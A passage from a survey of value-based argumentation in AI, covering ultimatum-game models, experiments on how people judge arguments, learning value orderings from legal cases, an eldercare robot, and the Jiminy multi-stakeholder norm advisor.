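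| Offer | If the responder accepts | If the responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | promotes both players' money, generosity and the responder's contentment; demotes equality | promotes generosity; demotes the proposer's money and contentment |
| Equal | promotes both players' money, generosity and the responder's contentment | promotes generosity; demotes the proposer's money and contentment |
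| Fair | promotes both players' money; demotes equality | demotes the proposer's money |
| Low | promotes both players' money and the proposer's contentment; demotes equality and the responder's contentment | demotes the proposer's money and contentment |

The responder knows the offer when she chooses, so a ranking of values is enough to determine her answer. Accepting a low offer promotes her money, at the cost of equality and her own contentment. She accepts if she ranks her money above both, as the Machiguenga seem to. She also accepts if she ranks the proposer's money or contentment above both, though few people would feel that way about a stranger. Otherwise she rejects it.

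The ranking also predicts which other offers she will reject. If her contentment comes first, then her money, then equality, she rejects a low offer but accepts a fair one because it doesn't threaten her contentment. If equality comes first, she accepts only an equal split and rejects even an offer of 60%.

That second ranking matches the behavior of the Au and Gnau, who rejected offers both above and below half, but the ethnographic explanation does not involve equality. In these societies, accepting a gift creates an obligation that the giver may call in later, so people often refuse large gifts they did not ask for. None of the model's six values represents freedom from obligation. A ranking can therefore predict people's choices correctly and still misrepresent their reasons.

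### What a proposer should expect

The proposer has a harder problem, because the result depends on what the responder does. In the 2012 model, he picks a joint action he would like, such as a low offer that the responder accepts, and argues for his part in it. The critical question about other agents' choices leads to the objection that she may reject the offer. To answer it, he has to claim that she won't, which means guessing how she sees the situation and ranks her values. He may know nothing about her, and people who assume that others are like themselves tend to predict badly.

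Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore apply the method they used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, comparing the expected utility of each offer at every possible probability of acceptance. The proposer needs only his own weights to make this comparison. If one offer is best at every probability, he doesn't need to predict the responder's choice. If the best offer changes at some probability, he only has to judge whether acceptance is more or less likely than that.

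Suppose the proposer gives his own money a weight of 1, generosity 0.7, the responder's contentment 0.5 and her money 0.3. If acceptance is unlikely, an equal offer is best, because it is generous even if she rejects it. Once the probability of acceptance reaches 0.5, a low offer is slightly better than a fair one, and both are better than an equal one.

The method also works with several responders, because the proposer can treat them as one. If one person in six rejects a fair offer and people decide independently, the chance that a majority of three responders accepts is about 93%, but the chance that all three accept is only about 58%.

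### Predicted and observed offers

Atkinson and Bench-Capon then chose weights for seven of the societies that Henrich studied, starting with three types. For cooperative societies such as the Lamelara, they gave the most weight to generosity. For societies used to trade, such as the Orma of Kenya, they gave the most weight to the responder's contentment, since traders need good relations with each other. For solitary societies such as the Machiguenga, they gave weight only to the proposer's own money.

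The other profiles also draw on ethnography. Ache hunters in Paraguay leave their kill at the edge of the camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and the others share out the meat. Hadza hunters also share their meat, but many avoid sharing when they can. The two profiles are identical except that generosity has a weight of 1 for the Ache and 0 for the Hadza.

| Society | Weights above zero | Predicted offer | Most common offer |
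|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | generosity 1, own money 0.3 | equal | 50% |
| Orma | responder's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga | own money 0.3 | low | below 25% |
| Ache | own money 1, generosity 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | equal | 50% |
| Hadza, large camp | own money 1, other's money 0.8, equality 0.5 | equal if acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% |
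| Hadza, small camp | same as large camp | same as large camp | 20% |
| Gnau | own contentment 1, own money 0.5 | fair if acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 40% |
| Au | same as Gnau | same as Gnau | 30% |

The Hadza results are the most impressive, because one set of weights has to account for different offers in two camps. Responders in the large camp rejected 80% of low offers, so the model predicts an equal offer. In the small camp they rejected 31%, so the model predicts a low offer. Each prediction matches the most common offer in that camp.

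The model fails the same test for the Gnau. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that a high rejection rate should lead the Gnau to make fair offers. Gnau responders rejected 40% of offers, so the chance of acceptance was 0.6. The model predicts a low offer when this chance is above 0.4, but the most common Gnau offer was 40%. The model predicts fair offers only if Gnau proposers expected many more rejections than they got. The Au rejected 27% of offers, and their most common offer, 30%, was low, as predicted.

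The model's match with the Lamelara is also incomplete. Their most common offer was half, but their mean offer was 58%, so many of them offered more than half. The model never recommends this for their profile, because it counts offers above half as no more generous than an even split, and they cost the proposer more.

### How much the match proves

Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the weights describe their own opinions of the societies. The ethnography gives some independent support for ranking generosity higher among the Ache than among the Hadza, but it doesn't establish that the weight of the other player's money is 0.8. Six adjustable weights are also a lot for predicting which of four kinds of offer is most common. For each of the four, their paper includes weights that make it the best choice at every probability, so the model could have fitted any common offer. They propose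 testing the model properly by first measuring people's values, for example with a questionnaire, and then comparing its predictions with what those people do in the games.

Simpler theories also explain some of the results. When the model compares two offers, it assumes the same chance of acceptance for both, so a proposer who cares only about money always makes a low offer. Real responders accept low offers less often. Suppose a selfish Hadza proposer is choosing between offering 20% and offering half, which he knows responders always accept. In the large camp, where the chance of acceptance for a 20% offer is 0.2, that offer earns him 0.2 × 80, or 16% of the sum on average, which is less than the 50% he would keep by offering half. In the small camp, where the chance is 0.69, it earns him about 55%. He should therefore offer half in the large camp and 20% in the small one, even if he doesn't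 care about equality or anyone else's money. Those are the offers Hadza proposers made most often. The values are needed to explain responders who turn money down and proposers like the Lamelara, who made generous offers that nobody rejected.

Economists often explain rejections by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In a common version, a responder who is offered a share s of the money subtracts a penalty for getting less than the proposer:

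utility of accepting = s − α(1 − 2s)

Here 1 − 2s is the gap between the two shares, and α measures how much she dislikes being behind. Rejecting gives her zero, so she rejects any offer below α / (1 + 2α). If α is 1, she rejects offers below a third. This explains, with a single interpretable number per person, why people reject low offers.

But this version can't explain why the Au and Gnau rejected offers above half. People who are ahead subtract a smaller penalty, β(2s − 1) with β below 1, which is always less than the money they would get by accepting. The formula also implies that a dictator keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and gives half if β is above 0.5, so it doesn't predict a gift of $3. The value-based model can represent a fear of obligation, but only if its designers learn about that fear and add it as a value.

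Before dividing the money, proposers in *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009) chose whether the other player could reject the offer. A majority granted this power, which is hard for both theories to explain. A selfish proposer should withhold it, and so should one who cares about a fair distribution, since he could then choose the division he wants without risking rejection. Again, one could add a value, such as giving other people a say. The model could then describe the finding, but it didn't predict it.

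Reproducing people's choices does not show that they rank values. *Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming* (2020) reproduces survey answers about the dictator game with a different argumentation system, in which rules hold unless other rules defeat them.

### Do people judge arguments the way the framework does?

Choices in games test the model indirectly, because different reasons can lead to the same offer. Psychologists can instead show people the arguments and ask which ones they accept. Bodanza and Freidin (2023) report four such experiments in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, and to their knowledge they were the first to test VAFs this way.

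Their first experiment used Hal and Carla's case but replaced Hal with a woman called Martina. Sixty-four students at a university in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, read versions of four of Bench-Capon's arguments: that Martina may take the insulin to save her life (A), that this infringes on Carla's property (B), that she may take it if she replaces it (C), and that she doesn't have to replace it, because she would be allowed to take it even if she were too poor to pay (D).

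Participants said which values each argument promoted and how they ranked life and property. They then said which arguments were incompatible and which defeated others, and finally chose the winners of the debate. Bodanza and Freidin asked about incompatibility rather than "attack" because they thought people without training in argumentation theory might take "attack" to imply hostility.

In Bench-Capon's graph, an audience that ranks life first accepts A, B and D, and one that ranks property first accepts A, C and D. If participants reasoned this way, everyone should accept A and D, and people who put life first should also accept B, the argument that Martina may not take the insulin, as an objection they override.

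Across their experiments, Bodanza and Freidin found that people accepted arguments according to how important they considered the values involved, regardless of which arguments they thought attacked or defeated which. Participants mostly accepted only the arguments that promoted values they held. They rarely accepted an argument under every ranking of the values, although such objective acceptability is one of the framework's most distinctive predictions.

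Participants also often thought that one argument promoted several values to different degrees. Bodanza and Freidin therefore propose two changes to the framework. In one, an argument can have several values, and an attack fails if the target has a value that the audience prefers to all of the attacker's. In the other, an attack fails if the target is stronger than the attacker. An argument's strength is calculated by multiplying how far it promotes each value by that value's importance, then adding the results.

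The second change can alter the verdict on Martina. Suppose someone gives life an importance of 3 and property 2. She thinks D promotes life fully, so D has a strength of 3. She thinks C protects Carla's property fully and also helps to save Martina's life, to degree 0.5, so C has a strength of 2 + (0.5 × 3) = 3.5. D fails to defeat C, so she accepts that Martina should replace the insulin, even though she ranks life above property. In the original framework, she would have had to reject C.

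People also tended to change their view of how important the values were, depending on which conclusion they already favoured. This is harder to reconcile with a VAF, which takes the ranking of values as an input and derives the conclusion from it. If people adjust their rankings to suit their conclusions, a ranking they give after reading a dilemma may only reflect the verdict they have already reached.

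Other experiments raise doubts about the parts of VAFs that come from Dung's framework. Bodanza and Freidin report that Rahwan and colleagues found people accept an argument again once something defeats its attacker, but with less confidence than if nothing had attacked it. Gradual semantics such as the h-categoriser predict this loss of strength, but Dung's framework doesn't. Rosenfeld and Kraus found that a significant percentage of people accept arguments that conflict with each other, perhaps because some want to appear impartial. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) adds that people in the same debate can disagree about the graph itself, since arguments often leave premises or conclusions unstated.

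Bodanza and Freidin point out that these findings do not make a VAF wrong as a standard for reasoning, because people's judgements do not determine which inferences are correct. A designer may want a program to take more notice of objections than people do. The findings matter more when the program has to explain its reasoning. If the care program tells the old man that his argument for secrecy stands but that health outranks it, he may well hear only that the program has rejected his argument. If his daughter already wants to know about the tablets, she will probably accept the explanation whether or not the reasoning behind it is good.

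## Learning a value ordering from decided cases

If people adjust their stated values to suit a verdict, their past decisions may be better evidence of how they rank those values. Courts are a good source of such evidence because they publish their decisions and the reasons for them, and try to decide new cases consistently with similar earlier ones.

### Theories built from precedents

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, treat legal reasoning as building a theory that explains past decisions and gives an answer in a new case. They describe each case by its factors, which are features that favour one side. A factor favours a side because deciding for that side promotes a value. The wild animal cases have four factors:

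| Factor | Favours | Value | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | defendant | less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
| Plaintiff was earning his living | plaintiff | productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | plaintiff | property | *Keeble* |
| Defendant was earning his living | defendant | productivity | *Young* |

A decision shows which factors outweighed which, and so which values the court preferred. But the preference also depends on which factors a theory includes. Suppose the court has not yet decided *Young*, and each side builds a theory:

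- Young's lawyer leaves out land. Keeble won because he was earning his living, although he hadn't caught the ducks, so the court preferred productivity to less litigation. Young should win too.
- The rival's lawyer includes land. *Keeble* now shows only that productivity and property together outweigh less litigation. The lawyer adds, without any precedent, that less litigation outweighs productivity alone, and the rival wins.
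- The rival's lawyer could instead accept the other side's reading of *Keeble* but point out that the rival was earning his living as well. A decision for the rival then promotes both productivity and less litigation, while a decision for Young promotes only productivity.

The first two theories explain both precedents but rank productivity and less litigation in opposite orders. The third needs only the assumption that two values together are better than either alone. Bench-Capon and Sartor find this reasonable in most cases, but not when promoting one value interferes with the other.

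They suggest preferring a theory that explains more cases, contains no contradictory preferences and uses fewer factors. Suppose someone like Keeble hunts ducks on common land. A theory without the land factor predicts that he will win. A theory that includes it gives no answer until someone adds another preference. If he wins, the land factor was an unnecessary complication, and if he loses, it was needed. New decisions can therefore test an inferred ordering.

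### CATE and AGATHA

In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) tried this method on American trade secrets law, where a company typically claims that someone has misused its confidential information. Their program, CATE, lets a user assemble a theory and then runs it on cases. They took 26 factors from an earlier system and assigned them to five values: confidentiality agreements, reasonable efforts to protect a secret, legitimate means of competing, questionable means, and the worth of the secret.

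Thirteen factors favour each side, so there are about 67 million ways to compare a set of plaintiff factors with a set of defendant factors. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Factors, Issues and Values* that the number of such comparisons grows exponentially with the number of factors and far exceeds the number of precedents. Comparing sets of values instead reduces the number. In CATE, the plaintiff's factors promote five values and the defendant's promote three, which leaves 217 comparisons.

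Chorley and Bench-Capon built and refined three theories using 14 cases and tested them on 18 others. Their "safe" theory contains only rules that its precedents strictly justify, and their "simple" theory uses as few factors as possible. For the "value driven" theory, they chose an ordering first and then looked for cases that supported it, rather than deriving the ordering from the precedents.

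The table shows the errors each theory made when it used all 26 factors and let the highest-ranked one decide. A failure to give an answer counts as an error. The last row adds a simple comparison, the errors made by always predicting that the plaintiff wins:

| Theory | Errors in 14 building cases | Errors in 18 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 4 |
| Simple | 1 | 6 |
| Value driven | 0 | 4 |
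| Plaintiff always wins | 7 | 4 |

On new cases, the theories did no better than a rule that ignores the facts. Other ways of comparing factors produced between three and eight errors. Adding up weights worked better, and with all the factors included, the safe theory got only one of the 32 cases wrong, compared with 11 for always choosing the plaintiff. But those 32 include the 14 cases that Chorley and Bench-Capon used to build and refine the theories.

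Chorley and Bench-Capon found some evidence that a value ordering learned from some factors can help rank others. When they added factors that a theory had not used and ranked them only by their values, the safe and value driven theories gave an outcome for every new case, often the correct one. But a ranking can't make up for a missing factor. Most versions got *Mineral Deposits* wrong, apparently because the court relied on a feature that no factor described. According to one commentary, the defendant could not reverse engineer a product loaned in confidence.

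*AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) automates theory construction. The program simulates two lawyers who take turns citing precedents, distinguishing them and answering with better matches. Each move changes the theory, and the program keeps the new theory only if the lawyer who moved would now win. It produced ten theories from the three wild animal cases. Some rank productivity above reducing litigation, and others do the reverse.

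As precedents are added, the number of possible theories soon becomes too large to search completely. AGATHA therefore scores theories as it searches, partly on simplicity and how well they explain the cases, and explores the promising ones. Chorley and Bench-Capon report that its best theories predicted outcomes about as well as IBP, the best program of the time.

### Learned weights

CATE's designers chose weights that respected the ordering they had inferred. *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (Grabmair, 2017) presents VJAP, a system that learns its weights. VJAP represents the values behind trade secrets law and the effect of each fact on them. For a new case, it builds a graph of arguments that balance these effects and compare the balance with the trade-offs in precedents. It then calculates a confidence value for each outcome. An optimization procedure adjusts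 the weights to fit past cases.

VJAP also writes legal arguments for its predictions. It derives both the prediction and the argument from the same graph, unlike the early systems that added an argument after a neural network had produced its answer. Its predictions looked promising compared with those of standard machine-learning programs, which give no legal reasons, but there were too few cases for a rigorous comparison.

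Artur d'Avila Garcez, Dov Gabbay and Luís Lamb connected learning to VAFs more directly by translating the frameworks into neural networks. In a simplified version, each argument is a unit with a constant input of 1, which keeps it switched on. An attack is a connection with a negative weight that takes effect whenever the attacker is on. The weight is large enough to switch the target off unless the audience prefers the target's value. The units that remain on once the network settles represent the accepted arguments.

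Training changes these weights to fit examples, and it need not preserve the ordering. Suppose the care program's network starts by ranking health first, so the objections from confidentiality and independence each have a weight of −0.1 against telling the daughter. If the examples show people keeping quiet when both values are at stake, training might change each weight to −0.6. Either objection alone would then leave the argument for telling at 0.4, so it would stay on, but the two together would reduce it to −0.2 and switch it off.

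The network has learned accrual, but a ranking of single values can no longer describe it. Because each attack has its own weight, health could also prevail over confidentiality in one pair of arguments and lose to it in another. The designers can add constraints to prevent this, but the network may then fit the examples less well.

### An eldercare robot that learns from ethicists

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe a robot that looks after an elderly person and learns its priorities from ethicists instead of courts. It has seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm, do good, avoid leaving the person without interaction, respect autonomy and prevent long immobility. In each situation, a decision tree trained on an ethicist's examples scores every possible action on each duty,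 from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction.

The training cases are pairs of actions for which ethicists agree on how each action scores on seven duties and on which action is better. A program then looks for rules that reproduce their judgements. Each rule sets a minimum for the difference between the two actions on every duty, and the first action is preferred if the differences meet all seven minimums. The program starts with minimums so low that any action would pass and raises them until the rules exclude every choice that the ethicists rejected. This produced ten rules.

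Suppose the robot has reminded a patient to take his medicine and he has refused. Its battery is full. Two of its six possible actions, reminding him again and trying to engage him, satisfy no duty and drop out. The other four differ on four duties:

| Action | Readiness | Minimising harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn him that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
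| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go back to waiting for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Warning him is better than notifying the overseer on autonomy and equal on every other duty, so the robot prefers it without weighing one duty against another. Compared with waiting, a warning is 2 better on harm and 1 better on readiness, but 2 worse on doing good and 1 worse on autonomy. Under one of the ten rules, the robot prefers an action that is at least 1 better on harm, as long as it is no more than 2 worse on doing good, no more than 1 worse on commitments and no worse on immobility. Any loss of autonomy is allowed. By this rule the robot prefers warning to both waiting and charging, so it warns him.

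Liao and colleagues then express this decision as a Dung framework. Four arguments each support an action on the ground that its consequences are acceptable. Six more are objections, one of which is that charging has unacceptable consequences, given the rule about harm and the consequences of warning. Nothing attacks the argument for warning. The only extension contains that argument and the three objections that rest on it, and these objections defeat the arguments for the other actions.

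The robot can therefore tell the patient that reducing harm outweighed keeping its battery charged, even with some loss of his autonomy. Liao and colleagues prove that the framework always supports the same actions as the robot's own sorting procedure, so it explains decisions without changing them. But the framework doesn't link the rules to the cases behind them, which they leave to future work, so the robot can't tell the patient why avoiding harm can justify any loss of autonomy.

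Their second example concerns facts. The robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged. By default, a full reading rules out a low one, but only if the battery is working normally. The robot also has the information that the battery is not working normally, so it accepts the low reading and rejects the full one.

The learned rules agree with every training case, but two of them contradict each other in the new situation. Charging now scores 2 for readiness, so it is 3 better than waiting on that duty and 2 worse on doing good. Under one rule, charging is better because a gain of 3 in readiness outweighs a loss of 2 in doing good. Under another, waiting is better because a gain of 1 in doing good is enough to outweigh a loss of 3 in readiness. Liao and colleagues say that the same objections apply as before, but their definitions add a new one, from charging against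 waiting. The robot still warns the patient, since warning beats both.

### Measuring what people and language models put first

Choices alone can be ambiguous evidence of someone's values. Enrico Liscio and colleagues (2025) used a large survey about energy policy in which people chose between options and explained their choices in writing. Sometimes the explanation suggested a different value from the choice. Estimates of people's preferences improved when the method dealt with these inconsistencies instead of relying on choices alone.

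Researchers can also measure a language model's priorities by giving it dilemmas. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2025 paper by Andy Liu and colleagues, describes a program that writes scenarios in which two values from a chosen list conflict, then ranks the values by which ones the model's responses favour. Models shifted away from protective values, such as harmlessness, and towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy, when they answered a simulated user freely instead of choosing from fixed options.

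A ranking taken from multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. Putting a detailed ordering into a model's instructions brought its behaviour only moderately closer to that ordering.

### Whose decisions, and where

An inferred ordering also depends on who made the decisions. The robot learns only from cases on which the ethicists agreed, so it has no examples of the disputes where guidance would be most useful. Applying its rules still produces answers in some of those disputes, by extending judgements about easier cases.

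Groups of judges cause a different problem, because their decisions can be inconsistent even if each judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank the care program's values as follows:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | health | confidentiality | independence |
| B | confidentiality | independence | health |
| C | independence | health | confidentiality |

Majority decisions can put health above confidentiality, confidentiality above independence, and independence above health, so no ordering fits all three. CATE does not allow a user to add a preference that contradicts those already in a theory, so the user must first delete an earlier one. This means someone must decide which precedent to ignore, and the precedents may provide no basis for that choice.

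Even a consistent ordering may apply only where and when the judges made their decisions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that attitudes to the death penalty in Georgia and Minnesota were very different in the 1970s. A program that learned from one state's courts would have mispredicted the other's decisions, and one trained on both states' cases might have matched neither. The same problem could arise if the care program's designers train it on families in which children usually manage their parents' medicines. It may then tell the daughter even when the old man expects to manage his own.

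## The Jiminy advisor: reconciling the norms of several stakeholders

If other families' decisions are a poor guide to what this old man expects, the care program's designers could ask the people concerned, but they would get several answers. The old man and his daughter already disagree, the company that built the program wants to avoid lawsuits, and the law protects medical information but allows exceptions. All of them are stakeholders, people or institutions that the program's behaviour affects, and their norms conflict.

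*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a component for such conflicts, named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. Nobody can consult the stakeholders every time a machine has to act, so the component contains an "avatar" for each of them. Liao and colleagues argue that a stakeholder who wrote all the norms would favour its own interests. One person may also want different things in different roles. As pedestrians, people want a self-driving car to hit a wall and kill its passenger rather than kill several pedestrians, but they would not want to buy such a car.

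### Stakeholders as sets of norms

Each avatar consists of three kinds of norms. A constitutive norm defines what a fact counts as, for example that a signature on a document counts as a contract. A regulative norm creates an obligation, and a permissive norm creates an exception to an obligation. The stakeholders share a vocabulary, a list of facts and a list of which statements conflict. They don't need to share a moral theory, because Jiminy uses their norms regardless of how they arrived at them.

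Jiminy combines facts and norms into arguments in the style of ASPIC+. That framework builds arguments step by step from premises and rules, derives attacks from conflicts between their steps, and uses preferences to determine which attacks succeed. In Jiminy, facts outrank all norms, and constitutive and permissive norms outrank regulative ones. Two conflicting obligations start out with equal rank.

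If no norm applies to the facts, the machine acts as usual. Otherwise, Jiminy first works out separately what each stakeholder's norms recommend. If a hospital's sensors detect smoke and everyone's norms favour sounding the alarm, Jiminy recommends sounding it. If the recommendations conflict, it can take three more steps: combine all the arguments, combine all the norms, or decide whose norms take precedence.

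### A smart speaker detects a threat

The main example is a smart speaker that records conversations in a household and finds information about a danger that could cost many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The three stakeholders have six norms:

| Stakeholder | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the speaker | the speaker must comply with the law |
| Law | the manufacturer does business legally in Norway | it must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law |
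| Household | the speaker collects data | it must protect privacy |
| Household | the speaker finds a threat | it must report the threat |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | it must collect data without permission |
| Manufacturer | the manufacturer is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business legally there |

In the shared list of conflicts, the argument for protecting privacy and the argument for complying with the law attack each other, as do the arguments for protecting privacy and for collecting data without permission. The argument for privacy also attacks the argument for reporting, and the argument for collecting data attacks the argument for complying with the law, but neither of these attacks is mutual.

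Considered separately, the three stakeholders' norms lead to incompatible recommendations. The law's norms lead to complying with the law, the manufacturer's to collecting data, and the household's to protecting privacy only. Both of the household's norms apply, but its argument for privacy defeats its argument for reporting. The law's norm about the GDPR has no effect yet, because nothing in the law's own norms establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway.

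Jiminy then puts all the arguments into one graph, adding attacks between arguments from different stakeholders. The graph has two preferred extensions. In one, the argument for collecting data defeats the argument for privacy, so reporting the threat is also acceptable. The other contains the argument for privacy, but not the arguments for collecting data or reporting the threat. The argument for complying with the law is in neither extension, because the arguments for collecting data and for privacy both attack it, and only the argument for privacy could defend it against the argument for collecting data.

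Next, Jiminy combines the stakeholders' norms, which makes a new argument possible. The manufacturer is registered in Norway, so by its own norm it does business there, and by the law's norm it must therefore comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder could have built this argument alone. The new argument conflicts with collecting data without permission, and there are now three preferred extensions instead of two.

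Combining norms can also settle a dilemma. In a variant of the example, the law replaces its GDPR norm with one that permits companies doing business legally in Norway not to protect privacy. The manufacturer's norm about registration makes this permission apply. The permission defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

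In the original example, Jiminy has to use its own norms about precedence. If the speaker collects data, the law takes precedence over the manufacturer. If it finds a threat, the law takes precedence over the household, and if there is no threat, the household takes precedence over the law. The speaker collects data and has found a threat, so the first two norms apply. The argument for complying with the law now defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data, and they no longer defeat it. Since the argument for privacy was the only objection to reporting, the speaker should both comply with the law and report the threat.

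| Step | Change to the graph | Obligations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the arguments | adds attacks | collect data and report; or protect privacy |
| Combine the norms | adds arguments, with their attacks | comply with the law and the GDPR, and report; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Apply precedence | revises attacks | comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

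The paper's abstract lists adding arguments before adding attacks, but the example follows the order in the table.

Norms about precedence produce arguments, much as preferences do in Modgil's extended frameworks. Jiminy takes a candidate set of arguments, revises the attacks according to any precedence the set contains, and keeps the set only if it is still an extension. If a dilemma remains, Liao and colleagues suggest either leaving the machine free to choose or giving it the obligations from as many compatible extensions as possible.

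Jiminy can explain its recommendation by tracing it back through the graph. The speaker reported the threat because the household's norm requires it; the law in this example has no norm about reporting. The only objection was privacy, and that objection failed because the speaker must comply with the law, which takes precedence over the household when there is a threat. The household may be surprised that its own norm led to the report, since the same norm had failed when Jiminy considered the household separately.

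### Where the recommendation comes from

The shared list of conflicts influences the result as much as the norms do. It marks complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible, although the GDPR is a law that protects privacy. When there is no threat, the household takes precedence over the law, so under the same definitions Jiminy recommends that the speaker protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but drops the obligation to comply with the law.

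Liao and colleagues also treat the threat as a fact that no stakeholder can dispute. They acknowledge that people could argue about whether something legally counts as a threat, but they make this simplification to keep the example short. If the speaker mistook a film for a real plot, the law would still take precedence over the household, and none of the norms could prevent it.

If constitutive norms determined whether there is a threat, a stakeholder could try to classify the situation in whichever way gives it precedence. Liao and colleagues therefore require the classification to be acceptable before taking precedence into account, so that a stakeholder cannot use its precedence to defend the classification that gave it precedence. If two classifications attack each other equally, however, both remain possible and the dilemma may persist.

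Permissions are easier to exploit, because they outrank obligations regardless of who wrote them. Suppose the manufacturer added a norm that a device collecting data may leave privacy unprotected. This would defeat the household's argument for privacy once Jiminy combined the arguments. Norms about precedence could not restore that argument, since they only affect conflicts between arguments of the same type. Liao and colleagues want the norms to be public so that others can scrutinise them. This might expose such a permission but would not stop it from taking effect.

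Jiminy's rule for comparing arguments that draw on several stakeholders excludes any stakeholders the two arguments share and compares the rest, which has another odd effect. The GDPR argument uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while the argument for collecting data uses only the manufacturer's. Once the manufacturer is excluded, the second argument has no stakeholder left to compare with the law, so by the printed definition the GDPR argument wins even if the manufacturer takes precedence over the law.

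### Voting, and ranking values

Liao and colleagues reject deciding by majority, and the speaker example helps show why. If each stakeholder voted for what its own norms recommend, complying with the law, protecting privacy and collecting data would each get one vote. Jiminy's recommendation, to comply with the GDPR and report the threat, would get none. This is because the GDPR argument depends on norms from two stakeholders, and the household's objection to reporting fails only when the law's argument defeats it.

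In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) adds that stakeholders who vote separately can't share arguments that might have changed the others' minds. But voting gives every stakeholder equal influence, whereas in Jiminy one argument from a stakeholder with precedence can defeat a norm that ten others share.

An earlier version of Jiminy did use values to choose between extensions. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The parents' norms require it to tell the parents and not the police, the manufacturer's norms oppose reporting customers, and the law's norms require it to call the police. One preferred extension supports calling the police and the other opposes it. Each norm serves one or more values, and the system chooses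 the extension whose values rank higher, with legality first and health last.

The extension for calling the police serves legality and health, and the other serves health and four values ranked between those two. If the system compares the highest value in each extension, it calls the police, although two of the three stakeholders oppose this. If it compares the lowest, the extensions tie. Kaci and van der Torre's optimistic and pessimistic readings of a preference differ in a similar way.

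The 2023 version has no general ranking of values or stakeholders, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. Liao and colleagues compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above the others. But a VAF could use values to make the choice that Jiminy makes with its norms about precedence. Suppose the arguments for reporting and for collecting data carry the value of safety, the argument for privacy carries privacy, and the other two carry legality. An audience that puts legality first accepts the same obligations as Jiminy. If safety comes first, the speaker collects data and reports the threat, and if privacy comes first, it protects privacy and complies with the GDPR. These three outcomes are the same extensions that combining the norms produced.

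Ranking stakeholders has the advantage that nobody has to decide which value each norm serves. Jiminy's ranking can also change with the situation, whereas a VAF audience's value ordering is fixed. In a VAF, audiences that disagree are left to deliberate about a shared ordering, but a smart speaker that has just detected a threat can't wait for them to finish.

However, ranking stakeholders gives all of a stakeholder's norms the same rank, so the household's norm about reporting, which protects people's lives, ranks no higher than its norm about privacy, which protects its conversations. Jiminy's explanation also identifies only whose norms took precedence. If the household asks why the law should come first when there is a threat, the likely answer is that lives matter more than privacy in that situation. That answer ranks values, and the norm that puts the law first contains the result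 of the ranking but not the reason for it.

### Who writes the rules, and who is missing

Liao and colleagues assume that the norms about precedence are given and say only that their source depends on the domain. Whoever writes these norms has great influence, because the norms apply where the stakeholders' own norms leave a case unresolved. The manufacturer would be a natural choice, since it builds the component, but it is also one of the stakeholders. If the stakeholders wrote the norms together, they would have to agree about precedence in advance, when each could foresee which norms would favour it.

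In an extended abstract of the 2023 paper, Liao and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't just settle such dilemmas before they release the machine, because its stakeholders change during its lifetime. With Jiminy, designers can add or remove a stakeholder without rebuilding everything, and can trace which stakeholder supported which decision.

Adding a stakeholder requires precedence rules as well as norms. Suppose a smart speaker's recordings include a guest's conversation. The guest has no avatar, so no argument in the graph represents the guest's interests unless another stakeholder has written a norm that protects visitors. If the designers add an avatar for guests but no rules about its precedence, its conflicts with other stakeholders may end in ties, and the speaker may be unable to decide. The number of pairs to rank in each kind of situation also grows, from three with three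 stakeholders to fifteen with six.

A person can also go unrepresented even when their group is a stakeholder. The household is a single stakeholder, so no rule can distinguish the person whose conversation raised the alarm from the people living with them. In the smart home example, the teenager's only contribution is a claim that smoking for medical purposes isn't illegal, which is grouped with the parents' norms as part of the family's. The claim fails because sensors indicate that the smoking is recreational. The care program would have the same problem if it treated the old man and his daughter as one family.

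### Successors and tests

Liao and colleagues support their design with definitions, proofs and worked examples, but not with a running system or user tests. They suggest that a self-driving car with little time could act on the best recommendation available at its deadline, since each step makes the set of candidate extensions much larger. Stopping early could change the recommendation, because the answer in the speaker example changes from step to step.

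Alcaraz has adapted Jiminy to supervise an agent that learns by trial and error, and has tested the system with the agent driving a taxi in a simulated environment. After each action, the stakeholders' avatars argue about whether a norm applied. In one example, stopping on the road is forbidden, but the taxi company's avatar argues for an exception for taxis. The police's avatar answers that the exception doesn't hold on a high-speed road or if there is a parking space nearby. A fixed ranking of the stakeholders breaks ties, and if the argument is still undecided, the norm doesn't apply.

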